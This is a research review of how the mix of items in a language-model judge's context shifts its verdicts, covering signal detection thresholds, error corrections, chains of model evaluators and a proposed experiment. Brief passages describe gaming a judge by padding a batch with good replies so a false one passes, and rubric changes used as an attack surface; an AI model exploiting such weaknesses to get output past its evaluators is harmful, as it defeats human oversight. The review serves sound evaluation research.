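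The instructions can also reverse the direction of the shift. One Qwen model's second answer moved towards its first in 12% of pairs when it was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant.

In Armstrong's pairs, unlike in a batch of unrelated items, the answer to one question bears on the other. If chess is a sport, that is some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby, whereas a verdict on one customer-service reply is almost no evidence about the next. The experiment shows that a single earlier answer can have a large effect in either direction, but the size of the effect may not carry over to unrelated items.

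### Items without verdicts

Other items can shift an answer even when the context contains no earlier answers. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), seven Gemma and Qwen models read eight shopping problems, then chose between a standard and a premium version of a different product. Each problem described either a treat or upgrade or a routine purchase, and none included the shopper's choice. The models picked the premium version 49% of the time when all eight problems were about routine purchases and 74% of the time when all eight were about treats or upgrades.

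This is a form of assimilation, though the judge had nothing to copy. Sun and colleagues explain it with a theory of human choice, in which people first decide what kind of problem they face by comparing it with problems they remember. How much someone will pay for jam, for example, depends on whether they see it as a luxury or a staple. Similarly, a curt reply can be seen as rude or efficient. If the rest of a batch raises questions of tone, the judge may treat curtness as a matter of tone too, without changing its standard for rudeness.

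The theory predicts that context matters most when an item could belong to either category, and the results fit. Descriptions of the shopping situation had the most influence on products that were neither clearly treats nor clearly practical, and on choices where the model had no strong preference to begin with. The second finding is measured in log-odds, so it is not just a result of near-certain choices having little room to change in probability.

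The evidence for the rest of the theory is weaker. Under this part of the theory, people who see a purchase as a treat will care less about price and more about quality, but the models changed in both ways in only 26% of the combinations of model and shopping cue. The experiment also varied the purpose of a purchase, not the quality of the items. A shopper who has been buying treats may well want another, so a model that moves towards the premium version could be making a sensible guess about what the shopper wants.

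In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, by comparison, the facts of past cases produced contrast even without the decisions. So items can push a verdict in either direction even without earlier verdicts. Perhaps they produce assimilation when the judge uses them to work out what kind of case it is judging, and contrast when it uses them to gauge how bad the case is. No experiment has tested that idea directly.

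### Opposite effects at the same time

People can show both contrast and assimilation in a single judgment. Moon and Kwon (2022), in *Attractive and repulsive effects of sensory history concurrently shape visual perception*, asked 32 people to report which way a field of dots was moving. The reports appeared to shift towards the direction of the previous dots, but people answered so accurately that the previous direction and the previous answer were almost identical (correlation about 0.99). Reports shifted away from the previous direction when Moon and Kwon compared trials with the same previous answer, and towards the previous answer when they compared trials with the same previous direction. The two effects were roughly additive.

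Ratings of faces show the same combination. *Sequential effects in preference decision* describes a 2015 experiment by Pegors and colleagues in which people alternated between rating how attractive a face was and how dark its hair was. The previous response produced assimilation, and the previous face produced contrast. The balance can also depend on how long ago an item appeared. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* describes a 1968 loudness experiment in which the last sound pulled the next judgment towards it, while the sounds two to five places back pushed the judgment away from them.

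The nearest equivalent in models is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the refund experiment, which moved towards the decisions in past cases and away from their facts. If the two effects simply add, as they roughly do in people, the published figures give these results for a switch from past cases that deserved and got denial to ones that deserved and got approval:

| Past cases | Effect of the decisions | Effect of the facts | Net change in approvals |
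|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the new request | +40 points | −30 points | +10 points |
| A different request under the same policy | +6 points | −17 points | −11 points |

The same model would show assimilation with one set of past cases and contrast with the other. The sums are only illustrative, because the 6-point effect could be chance and nobody has checked that the effects add. But they show how experiments on different materials could support opposite views without either being wrong, and how two large effects could cancel to leave a net shift near zero.

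The evidence is strongest for an effect of the other items, because it includes recent Claude and GPT models and doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. Earlier verdicts also matter, but less predictably. DeepSeek followed them, while Ministral and the three judges in Li and Ding's experiment seem to have moved away from them. Unrelated text has had little effect except in one small model, so the length of a history probably matters less than whether it contains judging. Order and format can each shift verdicts even when the mix stays the same, so their effects are the most likely to be mistaken for an effect of the mix.

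## Whether a shifted verdict is an error

A judge that flags the curt reply in one batch and passes it in another is inconsistent, but the shift isn't necessarily a mistake. When it's unclear whether a reply is flawed, a judge can reasonably take into account how common flaws are, as a doctor faced with an ambiguous symptom considers common illnesses before rare ones. Signal detection theory gives an exact rule for how far this should move the threshold for flagging a reply.

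### The best threshold when flaws are rare

Suppose the judge has to decide whether replies are factually accurate, and the evidence is uncertain. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such evidence comes from a flawed reply than from a sound one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Here p is the fraction of replies that are flawed. If half the replies are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, so the judge should flag a reply whenever the evidence favors a flaw at all. If 5% are flawed, the right-hand side is 19, and the judge needs much stronger evidence to flag one.

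Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the best threshold c for two bell curves of equal width as the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* shows that, with equal costs, this threshold also produces the most correct answers. For a judge with a d′ of 1.7, the best c is 0 at 50% prevalence and about 1.73 at 5%.

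The table works out what three thresholds would do for this judge with 10,000 replies, 500 of them flawed.

| Threshold | Flawed replies flagged | Sound replies flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 401 | 1,878 | 1,977 |
| c = 0.38 | 341 | 1,043 | 1,202 |
| c = 1.73 | 94 | 47 | 453 |

A judge that keeps the best threshold for 50% prevalence makes more than four times as many mistakes as one that adjusts. So a judge that flags less readily when flaws are rare may be using its information well.

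But the adjusted judge also misses four in five flawed replies, and it makes only slightly fewer mistakes than the 500 a judge would make by flagging nothing. Most companies would find it useless, because they care more about misses than about false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0.38, the middle row of the table. If it is 19 times as bad, the best c is 0 again. You can't tell whether a judge's threshold is right without knowing this ratio, which may not be in the judge's instructions.

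The adjustment should also be smaller for a judge that discriminates well. With a d′ of 3.5, the best c at 5% prevalence is 0.84 rather than 1.73. Either way, prevalence should mainly affect doubtful cases, since the evidence against a plainly false reply is strong enough to reject it at any ordinary prevalence.

People searching for something rare generally move towards this rule. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards reporting "absent", with no consistent change in d′. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Whether the shift is a mistake depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so it could be right for someone sorting spare parts but disastrous for someone looking for weapons in luggage.

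When psychologists set the rewards in an experiment, people often adjust their criterion, c, too little. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The best c was about −0.4, but participants without anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13.

According to research reviewed in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people also make less use of a prevalence figure in a written summary than of a prevalence they experience directly. In the screening experiment by Hida and colleagues, stating the true prevalence barely changed the verdicts, while batching changed many. This is not the same effect, because Llama's verdicts in batches moved in the opposite direction from what learning the base rate would produce.

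### When the batch is a poor guide

The p in the rule is the prevalence in the whole stream of items the judge evaluates. A batch is good evidence of p only if it is a fair sample, and even then a small batch can be unrepresentative. If 5% of all replies are flawed, about 13% of random batches of forty contain no flawed replies, and about 5% contain five or more. A judge that took each batch's share of flawed replies as the true prevalence would flag nothing in the first case and flag much too readily in the second. It should instead treat the batch as weak evidence and combine it with existing information about the stream.

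The judge has no access to the true share of flawed replies in its batch either. If it estimates that share from its own flags, its mistakes distort the estimate. The judge in the table, starting at c = 0, would flag 23% of the replies when only 5% are flawed. If it set its threshold for a prevalence of 23% and judged the replies again, it would flag 8%. Repeating this twice more would lower the flagged share to 2.6% and then 0.6%, and with further rounds the judge would end up flagging almost nothing.

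Many batches aren't random samples. A company might collect only the replies that customers complained about, or a researcher might build a test set that is half flawed to save money. Someone could also choose the batch to influence the verdict. Suppose the evidence in a false reply is ten times as likely to appear in a flawed reply as in a sound one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge that follows the rule flags this reply in a batch it believes to be half flawed. In a batch where it believes only one reply in forty is flawed, it needs a likelihood ratio of 39 to flag a reply, so it passes this one, whose ratio is 10. Someone could therefore get the false reply past such a judge by surrounding it with good ones.

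### A separate case for contrast

The rule supports a shift towards the common category, so it can't justify contrast. When most replies are good, a judge following the rule becomes less likely to flag the curt one, whereas contrast makes it more likely to. Llama tended to include more papers when relevant ones were scarce, which is a shift in the wrong direction. Missing a relevant paper is a serious mistake, but that doesn't justify the shift, because the mistake is just as serious when the model judges papers one at a time. The models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested on lists of harmful sentences seemed to shift in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount.

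Contrast is defensible when the task is comparative, because the correct verdict on one item then depends on the others. If a supervisor asks for the worst ten of the forty replies, whether the curt reply belongs among them depends on the other thirty-nine. The same is true of ranking answers, choosing the best of several drafts or awarding a fixed number of grants.

Levari and colleagues use everyday examples to show when a shifted verdict is an error. When yellow bananas become scarce, a shopper should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but when violent crime becomes scarce, a police officer shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault. The shopper's verdict is relative and the officer's is absolute, which is the same distinction educational testers make between grading on a curve and grading against a fixed standard.

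Instructions to judges are often unclear about whether ratings should be relative or absolute. "Rate the reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5" could mean helpful compared with the other replies or helpful by some fixed description of each score. If a judge's ratings change with the batch, the change is at least partly due to the instruction. But "mark the reply flawed if it contains a false statement" is clearly absolute, and a judge that applies it differently among good replies than among bad ones is making an error, even if it ranks the replies perfectly.

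### Can an absolute standard allow for prevalence?

Levari and colleagues point out that what counts as a tumour shouldn't depend on the other scans. A radiologist who knows that tumours are rare can still reasonably want clearer evidence before reporting one. Their rarity changes the inference from a blurry image without changing the definition of a tumour.

With the curt reply, the prevalence of false statements is relevant if the judge is unsure whether the reply states the refund policy correctly. But if the judge is unsure whether curtness counts as a flaw, its uncertainty is about the standard, and the number of rude replies nearby can't resolve it. Model judges can usually read the whole item, so much of their uncertainty in grading text is probably about the standard, which limits how often base rates can justify a shifted verdict.

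A rubric may also forbid using base rates out of fairness. A student with a borderline essay shouldn't fail because most of the class did, even if taking the class's results into account would make the examiner right more often. Base rates can also be counted twice if someone else uses the verdicts later. At 5% prevalence, the odds against a flaw are 19 to 1. If the judge allows for this and a person reading its scores allows for it again, they have in effect assumed odds of 361 to 1.

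### Medical examiners

Researchers who study examiners mostly treat contrast as a source of unfairness. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes examiners as building a standard from the performances they have seen, especially early ones, without realising it. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which contrast explained 24% of the variation in scores, more than the 18% explained by lasting differences in strictness between examiners.

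Yeates and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real exam for 113 third-year medical students. Between live candidates, some examiners also scored videos of student performances. Examiners differed in whether they saw a given video early or late in their session, and in whether they saw it after relatively strong or weak candidates. The scale ran from 6 to 27.

The strength of the preceding candidates made no significant difference to the scores for the videos. Position did, with early videos averaging 19.9 and late ones 18.6. The examiners had task-specific prompts and the correct diagnosis for each case, and they had earlier practised on benchmark videos and compared their scores. Yeates and colleagues suggest that specifying the task in detail may be one reason for the lack of contrast. If so, contrast is avoidable, at least when people judge items in sequence.

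### When the reference labels have shifted too

Most studies of model judges count a verdict as wrong if it disagrees with a human label. But human annotators usually work through items in sequence too, so their labels can shift in the same ways.

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson's *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011) compared assessors' verdicts on near-identical documents judged for the same query in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) test collections. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, the two verdicts differed in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the collection.

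Some of these differences seem to come from assimilation, where assessors repeat their previous verdict. In the largest collection, the second copy of a document was marked relevant, contradicting the verdict on the first, 3% of the time overall but 8% when the assessor had just marked another document relevant. Roegiest and Cormack's experiment found the opposite effect, contrast, with a 12-point gap between two sets of labels for the same documents. Even a perfectly steady judge would have disagreement rates with the two sets that add up to at least 12 points.

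Annotators sometimes notice the problem themselves. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) collects people's ratings of texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), then compares them with GPT-5's. One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have begun to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This is only one person's impression, but it describes contrast well.

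Processing labels can introduce contrast even when the annotator is consistent. In the annual WMT machine translation evaluations, organisers subtract the average score from each human score and divide by the standard deviation, sometimes within a single batch, as Knowles and Lo (2024) explain in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*. If the standard deviation is 10, a translation that scores 70 gets +1 in a batch with an average of 60 but −1 in a batch with an average of 80. This is sensible if the averages differ because one annotator is stricter, but if they differ because one batch contains better translations, it lowers a translation's score because the others in its batch are good. A judge that reproduced these labels accurately would have to score each translation relative to its batch.

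Tests of agreement with human annotators can therefore reward a shifted verdict. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators when no labels are known to be correct. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half the annotators.

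Agreement with human annotators is a reasonable test of whether a model resembles the people it would replace, but it can't detect an error that those people share. Three annotators might each read the same hundred mostly good replies and, because of the mix, all flag the same ten curt but acceptable ones. A judge whose threshold shifted as theirs did would agree with them completely, while one with a steady threshold would pass those ten and disagree with all three annotators. Showing each annotator the replies in a different order would help against order effects, but all three would still have seen the same mix.

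## What shifting thresholds do to chains of model evaluators

If someone only counts a judge's verdicts, a shifted threshold distorts only that batch's count. But developers also use verdicts to train, instruct or select the next judge or the model being judged. In such an evaluation chain, a judge labels a chatbot's replies, developers train the chatbot on the labels, and the replies improve. Flaws then become rarer in the next round, and the same kind of change shifted people's verdicts on dots and research proposals. So a chain can cause a threshold shift and may also pass it on.

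*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out an early plan for a chain of evaluators. A reward model learns from a person's feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to earn high scores. For tasks that a person can't assess unaided, each trained agent helps the person evaluate the next one. For example, someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel could have other agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and assess the prose.

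In this plan, a person still gives feedback at every step but does less of the work as the chain grows. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next. If the errors stay bounded, they argue, one could show that the whole chain is aligned one step at a time, as in a proof by induction.

### A chain from 2026

Some current chains run for hundreds of steps without human involvement. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on science, medicine, creative writing and following instructions. At each step, GPT-OSS-120B scores Qwen's answers against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and writes a diagnosis of each answer. GPT-5.1 then summarises the diagnoses, looks up stored notes from earlier steps, and revises the rubric. If Qwen meets the easier criteria, GPT-5.1 can raise the standard.

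The judge scores each answer in a separate call, so the other answers can't affect the score directly. The mix matters at the next stage, where GPT-5.1 checks diagnoses in groups of 32 for signs that the rubric has become too easy. The training method also compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question, so it discourages a middling answer when the others are good.

*Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly training can change the mix. It reports that after 25 training steps on scores from Gemini 3 Flash, the number of responses meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The true gain is probably smaller, because this checkpoint scored highest of ten on those same 81 prompts. Even the reported gain lowered the share of imperfect responses only from 74% to 63%, a much smaller fall than in the dot experiment, but a chain can repeat the process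 many times.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A developer can't tell how many flaws remain by counting flags, because some flags are false alarms and some flaws go unflagged. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges.

The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of flawed replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound replies it passes. If θ is the true share of flawed replies, the judge flags:

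observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of the calibration set and the new set.

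This method looks well suited to a chain because, unlike several rival methods, it stays unbiased when the share of flaws differs between the two sets. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when that share changes. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that developers normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets, though they acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break it. In batch evaluation, a different mix of items could also break it, even with the same judge and instructions.

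In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had already tested an earlier version of the correction on real verdicts. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had chosen the better one. The first answer won about 51% of the time in the test set, and they varied this share from 30% to 70% in the calibration set. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while their own method was off by up to 14 points.

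But the correction was much less precise. With the calibration set unchanged, its 95% intervals reached 13.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.5 points for the researchers' own method. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which averaged about 0.41 for this judge, so small errors in the measured rates became much larger errors in the estimate.

The test supports the correction when only the proportions in the calibration set change. It doesn't show what happens when the mix of items in the judge's context changes, because Landesberg and Narayan didn't vary that.

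Another of their experiments shows that a judge's errors can depend on the model it is judging. They calibrated a judge on answers from one version of Llama, using GPT-5's scores as the truth. The calibration worked for three other versions, but the judge overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few chains would produce a model that bad, but each generation's answers differ from those of the previous one.

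### When the threshold moves after calibration

Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on first-generation replies, of which 20% are flawed, and finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Training then reduces the true share of flawed replies to 5%. The table shows the corrected estimates the developer would get by still using the old error rates. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Judge's behaviour at 5% prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Replies flagged | Corrected estimate |
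|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.25% | 5.0% |
| Contrast | 0.95 | 0.90 | 14.25% | 10.9% |
| Assimilation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 5.65% | 0.8% |

With a fixed threshold, the correction recovers the true share exactly. With contrast, flaws appear to have fallen by less than half when they have fallen by three quarters, so a developer could abandon a training method that works. With assimilation, the estimate is about 80 flawed replies in 10,000 when there are 500, so a company could stop checking.

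The confidence interval wouldn't reveal either mistake. With 500 flawed and 500 sound replies in the calibration set and 10,000 new replies, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 13% for contrast and from 0% to 3% for assimilation, and neither includes 5%. Collecting more replies would narrow each interval around the wrong number.

The correction becomes even more sensitive when flaws are very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content by having a language model label a sample every day. The paper's version of the formula assumes roughly the same error rates for all items. The paper points out that if 0.1% of views go to violations, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about as many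 false flags as true ones.

Suppose this false-alarm rate doubled to 0.2% while sensitivity stayed at 90%. A correction based on the old rate would give a prevalence of 0.21%, twice the true figure. The doubling adds only one false flag per thousand items, so a slight shift in the threshold could cause it.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected estimate. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels nears the smallest change they need to detect. They also have people label part of each day's sample and re-estimate the error rates from those labels. This makes the correction much safer than calibrating once at launch would, provided the human-labeled sample is large enough to detect a small change.

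### How a shift outlasts its batch

A model starts each fresh context from its original threshold, whereas people can carry a shifted standard into the next batch. The shift may happen again if the new context also contains mostly good replies, but it won't build on the previous one unless something outside the context preserves it, such as training labels, a revised rubric, stored examples or a memory that the next judge reads.

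To trace a shift over two generations, suppose each reply has a badness score from 0 to 10. When the judge sees replies one at a time, it flags any that score above 5, so it passes the curt reply, which scores 4.5. In a first-generation batch of mostly good replies, contrast lowers the threshold to 4, and the judge flags the curt reply. The table shows what would probably happen when the next judge sees a similar reply in a fresh context.

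| What the first generation leaves behind | Second judge's verdict in a fresh context |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes the reply, because the threshold is back at 5 |
| Training labels | Flags it, if the judge has learned a threshold of 4 |
| A rubric that now lists curtness as a flaw | Flags it, but passes other kinds of reply that score 4.5 |
| The curt reply, stored as an example of a flaw | Probably flags it |
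| A note that curtness is the main remaining fault | Probably flags it |

Training labels could make the shift grow. If the second judge learns a threshold of 4 and contrast lowers it by another point in a batch of good replies, the judge will flag anything above 3, including replies that are merely brief. With assimilation of the same size, the threshold would rise from 5 to 6 and then to 7, and worse replies would pass at each step.

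The labels could also be worse than one would expect from the flag rate. In the illustrative example with 500 flawed replies out of 10,000, the contrast judge flags 475 flawed replies and 950 sound ones. Two thirds of the "flawed" labels in the next judge's training data would be wrong. With the fixed judge, about half would be wrong, only because flawed replies are rare.

This route requires a judge that labels items in batches, or whose instructions or memory depend on earlier batches. The scoring step in *AMARIS* doesn't label items in batches, but it uses a rubric that changes based on earlier batches.

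*RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge that learns from a copy of itself. The judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the copy scores its reasoning. Those scores train the judge, and the copy then receives the judge's new parameters. The training reward uses no human labels, so if training moved the judge's threshold, the copy's would probably move with it at the next update. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

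A revised rubric can affect every later verdict, but people can at least read it and see what changed. In *AMARIS*, the standard rises by design, and the system records each revision. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the standard needed to keep changing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, the model scored 38.9% after training with the initial rubric, 40.9% with the final rubric used from the start, and 41.2% with the changing rubric. Most of the gain therefore came from better criteria rather than from changing them during training.

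Rubric scores from early and late in training aren't comparable if the rubric has changed, so a developer needs an outside measure of progress, such as GPQA-Diamond. The choice of measure matters too, because *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) finds that changing a rubric can shift a judge's preferences, and those of models trained on its labels, while the judge's benchmark results look stable.

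Stored examples can influence the next judge through both their verdicts and their facts. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, four of seven models followed the decisions recorded for near-copies of a request, so a curt reply labelled "flawed" could lead a judge to flag similar ones. The facts could also make the judge more likely to flag a new reply, because it looks worse beside a curt example than beside an openly rude one.

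Memory can make the next judge stricter or more lenient. A note that curtness is the main remaining fault encourages the judge to flag curt replies, while a note that 95% of replies are now sound might encourage it to pass doubtful ones. Memory may also keep a standard steady. Wu and colleagues report in *AMARIS* that memory reduced back-and-forth changes to the rubric, and that removing it lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1% to 39.2%.

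### Whether shifts build up

A simple equation shows when a shift would keep growing. Let h be the fraction of one judge's shift that the next judge inherits, and s the new shift that each batch adds:

next shift = h × previous shift + s

Suppose each batch adds one point to the shift. If judges inherit none of the previous judge's shift, it stays at one point. If they inherit all of it, it grows to two points, then three, and so on. If they inherit half, it grows to 1.5 points, then 1.75, but never passes 2. This is one version of the question about accumulating errors that Leike and colleagues left open. The answer depends on h, the fraction inherited, which nobody seems to have measured for any judge. The shift each batch adds, s, might also change from one generation to the next.

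As the model under training improves, it changes the mix and so can change s. With contrast, better replies make the judge stricter, which pushes the model to improve further and makes the judge stricter still. The reverse can also happen, with worse replies making the judge more lenient. Assimilation counteracts such runaway change. Better replies make the judge more lenient, so more flaws go uncorrected. If flaws then become more common, the judge becomes stricter again, and their share may settle above zero.

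These loops are inferred, and they matter less if the model also gets feedback from elsewhere. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about audio, using a periodically updated copy of the model as its critic. The critic compares each line of reasoning with the others in its group, so its scores are relative. But the model also gets a reward for reaching the correct answer, and that reward doesn't depend on the critic or the mix of items.

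The source of a change in scores could be harder to find when several parts of a chain are trained at once. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several such systems, including one that trains a model and its rubric generator together and others that alternate between training the rubric generator and the judge. A falling score in these systems could mean worse answers, a harder rubric or a stricter judge.

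### Do copies of one judge err together?

A company that needs a million verdicts can run many copies of the same judge. If the copies make independent errors, their average becomes more reliable as their number grows, but if they shift together, it may hardly improve. Suppose each judge's shift varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the shifts of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average shift across n judges is:

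σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of 100 independent judges has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single judge. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, this rises to 0.71σ. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.95σ, which is barely better than a single judge.

Averaging wouldn't fully solve the problem for people either. The students in Levari's study shifted their thresholds in the same direction on average, so averaging over a larger group wouldn't remove the shift. But people differ in how far they move, as younger and older adults did when Devine and colleagues reran the ethics task. A mixed panel might therefore disagree about a dubious proposal, and whoever was collecting the verdicts could see that something might be wrong. Copies of one judge could all make the same mistake, with no disagreement to reveal it.

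Some evidence suggests that copies of a judge would shift together. In the threshold-priming experiment, GPT-4o showed contrast on most queries over repeated trials, and each trial resembles giving a similar batch to a fresh copy of the judge. But nobody seems to have given the same batches to people and to copies of a model and compared how closely the shifts agree within each group, so it is still an inference that copies are worse than a human panel.

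Copies can disagree on some items, because sampling randomness can change close calls and copies that see very different mixes could shift their thresholds in different directions. But random batches from the same stream mostly have similar mixes, especially if the batches are large.

Using different models may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Li and Ding's three judges came from different companies, and all became less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one. There is better evidence that panels reduce ordinary errors. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations caught differed by at least ten percentage points between individual models. A majority vote among three language-model labels caught more violations, with fewer false alarms, than a typical single model. They didn't test whether such a vote would also reduce shifts caused by the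 mix of items.

Leike and colleagues suggested that ensembles of agents might dampen mistakes, but also allowed for agents that share parameters or are copies of one another. Copies are unlikely to dampen a mistake they all make. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for chains in which model evaluators become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment. The survey describes this risk but doesn't measure it.

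Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini overrated code it had written itself by 0.065, measured against automatic tests. This is evidence against letting a model check its own work, but this bias can occur without any change in the model's threshold.

### The search for drift across generations

No published experiment seems to track a judge's threshold across successive generations of models trained on its verdicts. The closest work deliberately changes the judge or the items.

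*PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the standard that people intend it to apply, as the stream of cases changes. The researchers induced drift and found that repeatedly optimising the prompt could restore performance, though the results depended on the judge, the optimiser and the timing. This shows that a fixed judge can become less accurate on new material. It isn't direct evidence that the judge's threshold moved, because the new material may be harder or the intended standard may have changed.

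*Who Drifted* (2026) examines whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system it is judging. The researchers created drift by replacing the judge with a smaller model, or by keeping the model and telling it to be stricter. Known changes like these are useful for testing a detection method, but they don't show how often judges drift on their own.

In *Autorubric*, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The model may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter as the responses improved. If the judge scored each response in a fresh context with the same rubric, the model's decline is the much more likely explanation, because earlier responses could not have affected later verdicts.

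## How to test a judge for prevalence effects and limit them

Each of the three views has results in its favour, partly because no experiment has varied the mix, the earlier verdicts and the format independently. Such an experiment would cost little at current prices. It could extend the design of *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, which placed the same passages after good and bad openers, with more mixes, more test items and the controls the original lacked.

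### An experiment to decide between the views

The test needs borderline items, because a small shift in the judge's threshold changes few verdicts on other items. To find them, the experimenter has the judge mark a large pool of customer-service replies in isolation, ten times each, and keeps those it flags three to seven times. Some replies will land in that range by luck, so the isolated control has to use new calls. Many borderline replies have no clearly correct verdict, so the experiment also needs a second set of replies that people have labelled as flawed or sound.

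Each context holds 40 other replies in random order, followed by one test reply. Of the 40, 2, 8, 20 or 32 are flawed, which gives prevalences of 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%. The rubric defines a flaw in absolute terms and includes no information about how common flaws are, because otherwise a shifted verdict might be correct.

Each mix appears in four kinds of context. In a list with hidden verdicts, one prompt holds all 41 replies and asks for a verdict only on the last. In a list with visible verdicts, each of the first 40 replies is shown with the verdict the judge gave it in isolation. In the two conversations, the replies arrive one at a time, and the judge's recorded answer to each of the first 40 is that stored verdict in one conversation and "received" in the other. Reusing stored verdicts is better than collecting new ones, because an early shift in new verdicts could affect later ones.

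In the controls, the judge grades the test reply alone, after a single block of neutral text as long as the 40 replies, and after the same amount of neutral text split into turns. The neutral text can be anything unrelated to grading, such as the background reading that Pipal and colleagues used.

The last set of contexts keeps the number of flawed replies at eight but makes them much worse, for example abusive instead of rude. This set has four versions, which brings the experiment to 23 arms.

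The table shows what share of borderline replies each view predicts the judge will flag as the proportion of flawed items in the context rises from 5% to 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Context | Contrast | Following the majority | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, verdicts hidden | Falls at each step | Flat if judges copy verdicts, rises if they infer a base rate | Flat |
| List, verdicts visible | Falls at each step | Rises at each step | Flat |
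| Conversation, verdicts hidden | Falls at each step | Flat if judges copy verdicts, rises if they infer a base rate | Flat |
| Conversation, verdicts visible | Falls at each step | Rises at each step, probably most steeply | Flat |

Copying should be strongest in the last row because the verdicts there look like the judge's own replies. If a judge shows contrast with the items but copies verdicts, as DeepSeek did in the refund experiment, its line should fall when verdicts are hidden and flatten or rise when they are visible.

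Making the eight flawed replies worse should lower the flagged share if the judge uses the range of quality as well as the ranks. A judge that copies verdicts, infers a base rate or fills a quota should flag as many as before. On any of the three views, neutral text should produce the same verdicts as judging each item alone. If it doesn't, the length or format of the context is itself affecting the verdicts.

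The experimenter needs to decide in advance what counts as "flat", such as a change of less than five points between 5% and 80% prevalence, because a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large.

### Reading the results

The flip rate on borderline items is high even when the judge's standard hasn't shifted. If the judge flags a reply 40% of the time, two isolated runs will give it different verdicts 48% of the time. The flip rate between isolation and a batch is therefore hard to interpret until the experimenter subtracts the flip rate between two isolated runs. The net shift doesn't need this correction, because random flips in the two directions cancel on average.

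The judge's verdicts on the labelled replies give its sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Contrast should raise c as flawed neighbours become more common, and assimilation should lower it. Neither should change d′ much.

If the judge flags 80% of the flawed replies and 20% of the sound ones, 400 of each per arm are enough to detect a change of about 0.2 in c. The changes in the audit-and-repair experiment were smaller than that, 0.07 to 0.16 with the main wording. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 1,600 of each per arm.

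### How many judgments it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the size of an evaluation. For two independent sets of yes-or-no verdicts, it reduces to:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

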